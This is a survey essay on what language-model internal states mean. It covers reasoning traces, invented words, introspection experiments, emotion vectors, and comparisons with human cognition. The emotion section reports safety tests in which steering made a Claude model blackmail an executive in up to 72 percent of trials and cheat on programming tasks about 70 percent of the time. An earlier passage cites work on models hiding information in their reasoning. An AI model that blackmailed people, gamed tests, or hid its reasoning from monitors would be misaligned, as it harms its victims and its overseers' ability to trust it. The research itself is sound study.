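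Reasoning text can still be useful evidence. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a monitor may learn a great deal about a model's behaviour from the text even if it doesn't match the computation exactly. The man at the party may explain poorly why he is leaving, but the host can still learn that he is about to go.

### Steps through the wrong maze

When reasoning omits or misstates a cause, its words still have their ordinary meanings. Text can also help a model without meaning what it seems to mean. Young cites Roger and Greenblatt, who showed that models can hide information in ordinary-looking reasoning, much as Dingeto's small networks hid it in false descriptions. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning steps unrelated to the problem.

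It is hard to check every step of an argument in English, so they used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid and a formal language. A search algorithm called A* solves these mazes by keeping a list of cells to explore. It always picks the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. It prints a line whenever it adds a cell to the list or finishes with one. If the start is (2, 2) and the goal is (5, 6), the line for the neighbouring cell (3, 2) is "create 3 2 c1 c6". The cell is one step from the start, and its distance from the goal is |3 − 5| + |2 − 6| = 6.

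The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model saw only the correct routes, while another saw the steps of an A* search before each route. For a third, they shuffled the steps among the mazes, so each maze came with the search steps from a different one. They then tested the models on new mazes of the same type and used a program to check every step.

| Training data | Correct routes | Share of correct routes with valid steps |
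|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | – |
| Matching steps | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Shuffled steps | 83.3% | 0% |

The shuffled steps worked as well as the matching ones. With a different type of training maze, they produced 89.1 percent correct routes, against 56.2 percent for the matching steps. When the researchers shuffled only some of the steps, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they shuffled more. They concluded that the steps need to be consistent rather than correct.

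Someone with the key to the relabelled model's cipher could translate its reasoning back into English, but no key would turn the shuffled steps into a search through the right maze, because in training they carried no information about the maze they came with. They may help simply because each extra token gives the model another position at which to compute. In that case, the model could be computing a route through the actual maze in its activations at those positions while printing tokens that describe a search through another. If a probe could recover the actual route from those activations, the states would be about a different maze from the one the words describe.

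The model trained on matching steps wrote much more accurate records. Nearly all of its correct routes on familiar mazes came with valid steps, even though a single error made a whole record invalid. But training for correct answers did not reliably preserve this accuracy. In one case, reinforcement learning raised the share of correct routes from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of those routes with valid steps fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

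*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues that people treat the text a large model writes before its answer as a record of thought, and assume that the text and the answer are right or wrong together, largely because the text resembles English. The maze results are a good reason not to take that assumption for granted. They are weaker evidence about what the words in a chatbot's reasoning mean, because the maze models had a vocabulary of 944 tokens and had never learned to use them for anything but mazes, while a chatbot has learned to use "therefore" from millions of other texts. However, Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from fine-tuning an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters on the same mazes.

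### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Researchers can also give a model a new word and then ask the model what the word means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, mainly with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model.

They begin by adding a row to the model's input table, filled with the numbers for an unrelated word such as "accurate". Next they collect questions together with answers of the kind that the new word should stand for, for example answers of a single sentence. To each question they add "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Training then looks for the row E_c that minimizes

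average of ℒ(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where x is the question with the new word, y⁺ is an answer of the desired kind, and y⁻ is the model's usual answer. The loss ℒ falls as y⁺ becomes more likely, both in itself and compared with y⁻. All the other weights stay frozen. The output table gets no new row, so the model can read the new word but can't write it.

Then the researchers ask the model for synonyms of the word, or put a dozen open questions to it about what such answers are like. A larger model summarizes its replies to the open questions in one description. To test a synonym or description, the researchers use it in place of the new word and measure how much of the gap between the usual and the desired answers it closes:

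score = (result − usual) / (desired − usual).

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence answers in the training data averaged 1.2 because some ran over. One of the synonyms Gemma gave for the new word was "lack". When the researchers asked for a "lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The score is therefore (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65 percent. When asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed the main ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

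Across seven concepts, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap on average, the descriptions 83 percent, and the best single synonyms 39 percent. The descriptions did worst for a word that made Gemma use "like" a lot, closing only 32 percent. Even where they did well, the descriptions weren't purely Gemma's own account. The larger model could see how Gemma wrote its replies as well as what it said, and might have described the style.

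Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the new row's starting values rather than what training made it do. The row for using "like" started as a copy of the row for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of them closed more than 5 percent of the gap.

A synonym that passes the test has the same effect as the new word, but it need not have the same meaning. "The building is on fire" and "There is free cake downstairs" could both make people leave an office, though they mean different things. "Lack" may still mean absence to Gemma in nearly every sentence, and shorten answers only when a request uses it in an unusual way, as in "a lack answer". People might also guess that such a request calls for a short answer, since an answer that lacks most things is short. It would help to know how much shorter the answers become when the request uses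 another ill-fitting noun, such as "gravel".

In the essay *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt doubts that existing human words fit the concepts models form from trillions of tokens and many kinds of training signal. He thinks people will need new words to discuss these concepts with models. One of the group's experiments used a new word for a concept that has no everyday name, namely being more probable, according to a version of Gemini, than a given reference answer. The word worked 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the researchers put examples in the prompt instead.

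The argument is plausible for single words, and it fits Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that some of a model's contents may be alien. But the descriptions did about twice as well as the best synonyms, and English can often describe things it has no common word for, such as the day after tomorrow. The harder cases would be concepts that no description of reasonable length could capture, and seven concepts that people chose in advance can't show whether a model has any such concepts.

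The method also reverses the order that a label view would predict, because the new word gets its effect from the model's existing states. The layers stay frozen, so the word can only trigger something they could already do, and its spelling makes no difference. A language-first philosopher can reply that the layers learned what they can do from human text.

### Asking a model about an injected thought

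A self-report is hard to check if nobody knows what state the model is in, so Lindsey's main experiment adds a known one. He made a direction for bread by subtracting the average activations for other words from the activations for "Tell me about bread". He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the direction to the activations on some trials and nothing on others.

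A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought and named the right concept. The report had to come before the concept's name, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain the successes. Many of the failures still showed the concept's influence. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

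Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that an injected thought is also unusual, so a model might detect that something is odd without detecting anything specific to its activations. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to that concept. In one version, the model's only options were to report an injected thought or to report nothing. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in none of the ordinary trials, 10.9 percent of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5 percent of the trials with the obsessive prompt.

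In another version, the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B labeled 40.2 percent of the real injections correctly and mislabeled 37.6 percent as manipulated prompts. It labeled only 27.7 percent of the manipulated prompts correctly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that models are incapable of it.

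The researchers could not test Claude in this way, so their results do not transfer directly to it. Also, in their main experiment Llama detected injections best at layer 2 of 80, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model. A direction injected this early passes through almost the whole network, as a word in the prompt does, so it is less surprising that Llama confused the two.

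For the question of what a state means, whether the model identifies the concept correctly matters more than whether it can identify the concept's source. A person with a tune in her head can name it without knowing where she heard it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor the content of its states without having any information about where those states came from.

The evidence that models can name an injected concept is weaker. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injected thought in up to 53.9 percent of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. It named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those answers were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B also guessed "apple" more often than any other wrong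 word.

Other results suggest that detecting and naming depend on different processes. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the answer, Qwen still detected about as many thoughts. But it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers. Its wrong guesses came after about a dozen words, and its right ones often came much later. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and that the right name emerges because the continuing injection steers the text towards it.

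Even Qwen's detection of injected thoughts was less specific than it sounds. With one setting, 29 percent of its coherent answers also said that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 percent of the time it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either claim, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of its success.

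Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied how Gemma-3-27B detects injected concepts. They found features that make the model answer "no" by default, and earlier features that suppress these in response to many different injections. The model names the concept mostly with other components, in later layers. These findings are good evidence that detection involves more than a direction that happens to favour "yes", but they also support the view that the model detects a thought and names it by different means.

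They also found that the report depends heavily on later training. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma reported injected thoughts about as often without an injection as with one. In the finished model, removing a direction involved in refusing requests made it more likely to report the same injected concepts. Detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, with false reports in 7.3 percent of the trials without an injection.

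### What a report has to be caused by

Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. That dependence must be internal to the model, not run through text it has already written. The model must also have registered the state before reporting it. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

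Qwen's answer of "apple" shows why the second condition needs care. Its "yes" depended on the injection, since it never said yes in the 30 trials without one. But the concept it named hardly depended on which concept the researchers had injected. To name a state, a report has to change with the state's content. If the researchers inject ocean instead of bread, the model should say "ocean" instead of "bread".

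Even that isn't enough for a report, because ordinary steering does it too. If researchers add a strong direction for bread near the end of the network, the model prints "bread" whatever the question. The word may be a good clue to the model's state, as a word from the Jacobian lens is, but the model hasn't reported that state. Similarly, a person who shouts "Bread!" as she walks past a bakery expresses a thought about bread without saying that she has one.

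Lindsey's fourth condition is meant to capture this difference, and it is the hardest to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" when the numbers in an activation get too large. Its reports could be reliable, but nothing in the system would represent the activation as a state of the system. They suggest looking for an internal state that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and can vary independently of simple cues such as large numbers. Other parts of the model should also use this state, for instance to become more cautious. If a model detected an altered activation of ordinary size and then double-checked its answer, the case for calling this a report would be much stronger.

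The accuracy condition raises a different problem for the view that self-reports fix content. Lindsey can mark "bread" as correct because he made the direction from a prompt about bread, so he knows what the state is supposed to be about before the model answers. When he injected random directions or reversed concept directions instead, the model sometimes claimed to detect a thought, and its answers included "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", but he had no way to mark them. If a report fixed the content of the state it described, all of these answers would have been correct. All of Qwen's "apple" answers would also have been correct, and hundreds of different injected concepts would have meant "apple" whenever Qwen said so.

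A defender of the view can't explain where a state's content comes from by appealing only to reports that meet Lindsey's conditions. Those conditions require the report to match the state, so the defender would already be using the state's content to decide which reports count. There is still reason to exclude some reports, since no one thinks every careless remark settles what a person has in mind.

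Even when a model's report has the right kind of cause, that doesn't settle which word the model should use, either. If injecting a direction for hot led the original English model to report a thought about "hot", the same internal steps would lead the hot-and-cold copy to report a thought about "cold". Whether the copy's report is wrong depends on what "cold" means when the copy uses it.

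## How far the comparison with humans holds

The claim that thought comes before language can mean that children have thoughts before they have words, or that people can think without words. Both versions affect how much we can learn about models by comparing them with people. A child sees, grasps things and gets hungry for about a year before she says her first word, while a language model starts with random weights and learns from text.

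### Infants and people with aphasia

Babies can't describe their thoughts, so psychologists measure how long babies look at things. Babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen and let them watch a hand add a second doll. When the screen came down, the babies looked longer if there was one doll than if there were two. In 2004 Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke reported that five-month-olds from English-speaking homes notice whether one object fits tightly or loosely inside another. English-speaking adults tend to ignore this difference, and English, unlike Korean, doesn't have separate everyday verbs for the two cases.

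These babies distinguished things they had no words for. It is less clear that they had thoughts about number or fit, because a baby could keep track of two particular dolls without having any concept of two.

Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, provides a test of whether adults need words to think. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that they don't. They describe a double dissociation, in which some people lose most of their language and still think well, while others keep their language but have trouble thinking. Fedorenko's group has also found that the brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond when people work with numbers or figure out what someone else believes.

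*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* describes two people, S.A. and P.R., with extensive damage to the language network. Neither could name any pictures aloud, and P.R. could name only 2 of 60 in writing. The paper nevertheless concludes that people can understand events shown without words even when this network no longer works. The network is active when healthy people interpret such events, so activity in a brain area doesn't prove that a task depends on it.

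However, both patients could still match words to pictures. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo and colleagues, 2015) considers such patients a poor test, because people who have mainly lost grammar may still have inner speech. In the group's own studies, these people reasoned relatively well, while patients who had trouble even with single words did worse. But damage that removes so much language may also affect brain areas with other functions, so it is hard to tell whether the loss of words caused the poor reasoning.

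One older study makes a simple causal link less likely. As *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* recounts, Van Mourik and colleagues gave nonverbal tests to 17 people with global aphasia, the most severe kind. One group had almost normal abilities, another had specific problems with attention and recognition, and a third had severe impairments throughout. Their results on these tests did not depend on how well they understood speech. Hinckley and Nash repeated the study with 29 patients, most of them less severely affected, and found that attention and memory did vary with severity.

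Patients who reason well with almost no language show that adults can do much of their thinking without it. But they had language for decades before they lost it, so they can't show that people could have learned to think that way without words. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, point out that deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. Adults with aphasia have no marked trouble with theory of mind. People may therefore need language to learn how other minds work, but not to use that knowledge later.

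Language also seems to help with some kinds of thinking throughout life. According to Lupyan and colleagues, people with aphasia can find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, and healthy people have similar trouble focusing on one property when an experimenter interferes with their use of language. People without number words struggle with exact quantities even if everyone around them counts.

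Watumull gives a more radical reply in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*. He argues that the function of language is to create thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself, and not to express them. People with severe aphasia who reason well are a problem for this view, unless they have lost only the means of taking in and producing language and still have the system that creates thoughts. S.A. and P.R. had some understanding of words, so their cases can't rule out this possibility.

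### What the success of models shows about language

A text-trained model cannot learn about dolls and containers before it learns language, so any concepts it has came from words. If it can reason about many things, language must be a very good source of concepts.

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2024) treats the development of AI as an enormous experiment on this question. He argues that only systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across many subjects, combining information about people, places, causes and numbers. For example, he asked GPT-4o what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, and it answered that the roll would move towards the short leg. Systems that recognize faces or play board games can be excellent at one task but lack this range.

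His explanation is that language is compressed. Thirty seconds of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while *War and Peace* takes up about 3 megabytes. The sentence "the roll fell off the table" leaves out details such as the wallpaper and the light, so a system predicting what happens next has far fewer possibilities to consider.

Lupyan and colleagues add that words developed over many generations. Most children can learn number words, though hardly anyone could invent them. A vocabulary contains thousands of these ready-made abstractions, and a model that learns to predict text learns them too.

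The comparison between text and video has a confound, because text also contains other people's reasoning. A detective's written report explains why she suspects the butler, but a film of her working at her desk doesn't show those reasons. Text-trained models might therefore succeed because people have written down their thinking, not because language is compact. Lupyan and colleagues can accept this, since they see language as a product of collective intelligence, but it weakens Rothschild's explanation.

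A direct test would compare similar networks trained with and without language. Lupyan and colleagues predict that those trained without it could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with theory of mind and analogies. Video models have improved since Rothschild wrote, but developers usually train them on clips with captions, so they don't show what a network can learn without language.

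Rothschild leaves open how much human thinking owes to language. Models can acquire many abilities from text alone, but they train on vastly more text than any person reads, and people have other ways to learn. Steven Piantadosi has defended both the view that models can learn concepts from text and the view that human thought doesn't depend on language. These views are compatible, because text could carry human concepts to a model even if people had formed those concepts without language.

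### Learning from words without thinking in them

Rothschild also takes the success of language models as evidence that natural language is a powerful medium of thought. But a system can learn from language without thinking in it. Lupyan and colleagues similarly concede that the effects of language on human thought do not imply that people think in language.

Evidence from inside models supports this distinction. Models translated "lemon" better from an average of their activations in several languages, which would be surprising if their internal state for it were simply an English or Italian word. A model also tracked a line's width when the Jacobian lens showed no number words.

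Models use words as a medium when they write out their reasoning before answering. Lupyan and colleagues compare this to inner speech and note that it improves performance on many tasks. The improvement doesn't prove that the meanings of the words matter, since small models trained on mazes paired with the search steps for other mazes solved mazes just as well as models trained on the matching steps.

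Language could still give a language model's internal states their content, as language-first philosophers hold, even if the states don't consist of words. But learning from text doesn't prove that it does. The way people use words explains how the states arose, but whether it also fixes what the states are about depends on the theory of content.

### Emotion words

A baby can feel fear long before she learns the word "afraid", so she already has a feeling to apply the word to. A text-trained model has only the word and what people have written about frightened characters. If researchers find a state in the model that corresponds to the word, it isn't obvious what that state is.

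Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, twelve on each of 100 topics, such as finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. The model was told not to use the word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, speech and thoughts.

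The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, starting at the fiftieth token. If a_e is the average for emotion e and ā is the average over all the emotions, the vector for e is

v_e = a_e − ā.

They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

Researchers tested whether the vectors responded to more than vocabulary by using prompts that differed only in a number. In one version, a user says she has taken a certain amount of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. In another version, the user says she feels great and asks for more. The "terrified" vector was more active for 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000, but only in the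 later layers. The model had evidently combined the number with the rest of the message rather than just copying the user's cheerful mood.

The vectors' activation also correlated with the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then measured how strongly each vector was activated when the model read about each activity. Activation correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for the "hostile" vector.

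Steering with the vectors could affect these choices. When the researchers added the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity, the activity's score rose by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would then win 77 percent of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with the original scores also tended to have the largest effects.

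The largest changes came in safety tests. In a variant of the blackmail test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive in 22 percent of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, while adding "calm" instead reduced it to zero. In programming tasks that the model could pass only by cheating, it cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70 percent when steered strongly towards it.

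### Four claims about fear

People might describe results like these by saying that the model "has fear". That could mean any of four things:

1. The model represents the concept of fear.
2. It represents someone as afraid.
3. It is in a state that works like fear.
4. It feels fear.

A novelist writing about a burglar hiding in a cupboard represents the concept of fear, and represents the burglar as afraid, without being afraid herself. So the first two claims can be true when the others are false.

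There is good evidence that the model represents the concept. The vectors came from stories that did not contain the emotion words, and they generalized to very different texts. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared sentences about feeling an emotion with sentences about not feeling it. In early layers, the vector was about equally active at the emotion word in both, but in late layers it dropped almost to zero for the negated sentences.

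We can be less sure that "fear" is exactly the right name for the concept. Nobody in the Tylenol message is afraid, so a vector that responds to it might represent danger, or what a sensible person would feel on reading the message. One could tell these possibilities apart with a story about a man terrified of a harmless moth and another about a child playing happily beside a cliff.

The model also seems to represent particular people as having emotions. When a text described one person as calm and another as feeling a different emotion, the "calm" vector became active again in the later layers when the calm person was next mentioned. But the vector alone does not indicate whose emotion it is. The researchers found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's. These directions were the same whether the speakers were a user and the Assistant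 (the character the model plays in conversation) or two invented people. Something else, probably the attention mechanism, has to connect the emotion with the person.

There is also some evidence that the model is in a state that works like fear, and more evidence for a state that works like desperation. Danger makes the "afraid" vector more active, as we would expect of fear. The main evidence for its effects is that adding it made the model's replies harsher, as frightened people's replies sometimes are. The experiments on the "desperate" vector support both its cause and its effects, since it became more active after each failed attempt at a programming task, and adding it led to more cheating.

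Steering may exaggerate the resemblance, because it holds a vector at an unusual level throughout a task. Without steering, the vectors mostly reflect the emotion that matters for the next few words. If the Assistant tells a story about a terrified sailor, they reflect the sailor's fear. Someone who has had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the researchers found no vector that represented a similarly lasting emotional state in the Assistant.

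Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a persistent emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their emotions or talked about something else. The classifier chose the right emotion from 15 options between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent by chance. But on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little to do with emotion, so the classifier had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The model might still retrieve an earlier emotion through attention when it becomes relevant. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that it may be wrong to expect a transformer to maintain a persistent emotional state.

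They call these states "functional emotions" and stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything. None of the experiments tests whether it does. A novelist's thoughts about the burglar also affect what she writes next, and a stronger effect on the writing would not show that she was afraid.

Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the functional emotions matter even if the model is writing about a fictional Assistant. The model acts by playing this character, so what it represents about the character affects what it does. Similarly, an actor who really blackmails someone while playing a desperate man harms the victim, whatever the actor feels. This explains why the states matter for safety, but Sofroniew and colleagues thereby concede that the states may work as representations of a character's emotions and not as emotions of the model.

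### Whether human names fit

Some of these states may also do jobs that no human emotion does, in which case human names could mislead. Desperate people often reason badly, but when researchers steered the model towards "desperate" in one programming task, it cheated while writing calm, methodical text. Steering against "nervous" made the model blackmail more often and express fewer moral reservations, whereas people don't usually lose their moral reservations when they become less nervous. "Calm" might restrain extreme behaviour rather than act like a mood. On this argument, researchers should give such states new names, at least when the model is solving a problem and not portraying a person.

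Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that calling a model "desperate" picks out a measurable pattern with known effects on behaviour, and that people who avoid such words may miss or misunderstand what the model does. The comparison with humans also provides a baseline for noticing where models differ from them.

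Several points weaken the case for new names. In the blackmail test, the same "desperate" steering made the model's reasoning increasingly frantic, as the human name would suggest. People can also be desperate and methodical at once, like an accountant facing ruin who carefully falsifies the books. The vector that was active when the model planned blackmail was also active when it read the executive's plea to keep his affair secret. A new name based on its role in the model's plans would obscure this connection.

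Still, Sofroniew and colleagues chose 171 English emotion words, and their method produced a vector for each one, as it would have for 171 kinds of hunger or weather. Separate vectors for "jubilant" and "ecstatic" therefore don't show that the model itself treats these as two emotions. The relations among the vectors are better evidence, since nobody chose those. The vectors varied most along a line from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and for 45 emotions their positions on it correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of pleasantness. But they acknowledge that text about emotions may have much the same structure.

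*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating what a system observably does from the capacities people attribute to it. It coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. The emotion study is less open to this mistake than a conversation would be, because it measured and changed activations. Readers can still make the mistake by seeing the label "afraid" above a graph and assuming that the rest of the emotion is there too.

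### A workspace without a body

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory that the brain has a global workspace. On this theory, most of the brain's processes run separately and unconsciously, and a person becomes conscious of something when the workspace makes it available to all of these processes. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they compare the brain's workspace with the small part of Claude's activations that the Jacobian lens can read as words. They find many similarities, but also a long list of differences.

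In the brain, a stimulus either enters the workspace in a sudden burst of widespread activity after about a quarter of a second or fades away. Researchers have not fully shown that models have such a threshold, although their later layers quickly settle on one reading when the evidence in a text is ambiguous. The model's workspace can hold about 25 words at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory. But many of those words overlap in meaning, and later analyses found only about six separate ideas.

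The brain and the model also differ in their machinery. Dehaene and Naccache expect the brain's workspace to use special neurons with long connections, while the model's workspace consists of directions in the same units that do everything else. Loops between brain areas keep a thought active, whereas a transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each token. The model's many layers and its ability to read its own output may partly make up for the missing loops.

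Claude also has no body that could occupy a place or feel pleasure and pain, and nothing like the brain-stem systems that control sleep and waking. It keeps no lasting memory of a conversation. Every earlier word is equally available to its attention mechanism, which probably makes its sense of time very different from ours. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that it has any sense of being the same self over time.

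Which of these differences matter depends on the question. The type of neuron is a fact about what carries a representation, and Dehaene and Naccache consider it largely irrelevant to whether a machine could be conscious. It seems just as irrelevant to whether a state is about Paris. The lack of a body matters much more for fear, because a racing heart and an urge to run are part of how fear works in people, though a model could have an excellent concept of fear without either.

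Sofroniew and colleagues leave the question of feeling open, but Dehaene and Naccache expect it to disappear once scientists fully understand how a system processes conscious information. If they are right, a complete account of how a state works would also settle whether the model feels fear. They still advise caution about Claude because of the differences they list.

### Whether models think only by association

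Even if a model's states represent the world, the model may move from one to the next differently than people do. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) argues that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association, not by inference. Someone who believes that it rained last night and concludes that the ground is wet has made an inference, because the first belief gives her a reason for the second. Someone who thinks of France whenever she thinks of Paris may only be associating the two out of habit.

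They test for this by asking what can change a mental transition. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and vomits. Afterwards the smell makes her feel sick, even once she learns that the fish had been poisoned. Reasons can't remove an association. It weakens through extinction, when one thing repeatedly occurs without the other, or through counterconditioning, which attaches the opposite value to it. If only these methods can change a transition, it is probably associative.

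Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to ways of changing a model's behaviour. A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, will break the link, which looks like extinction. If a model tells users their questions are stupid, human raters can give those answers low scores until the model stops, which looks like counterconditioning. Changing a setting to make the output more random doesn't count, because it doesn't target any particular transition.

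Conversation is the difficult case. If a user tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, the model may stop calling Baltimore the capital of Texas, as though it had accepted a reason. A model can also read that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and infer that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this doesn't look much like associative learning. But they argue that what the user says cannot become the model's reason, because a thinker can act for a reason only if she believes it, and a model's beliefs would be in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

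The weak step is the claim that a reason must be a belief stored in the weights. Someone with severe amnesia may forget a conversation within minutes. If a nurse tells him that his wife has gone to the shops and he concludes there is no point in calling out to her, he has still made an inference. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgments as thoughts, so they would have to explain why an activation that lasts for one conversation could not be such a judgment and serve as a reason.

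The results on negation are also hard to explain with a simple link between a word and an emotion. Such a link should activate the emotion whether the text says that someone is afraid or that she is not. That is roughly what happens in the early layers, but the later layers take account of the "not". Association could still explain this if the model had learned a separate link for each whole phrase, but that becomes less plausible as the sentences get longer and more unusual.

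Gottlieb and colleagues say that their thesis is about transitions between states, not what the states represent. On some theories of content, the two are connected. If a state means "and" because of its role in inference, a purely associative system couldn't have a state with that meaning, however well it used the word. This doesn't follow if meaning depends on structural correspondence, because a purely associative network could still contain an accurate map.
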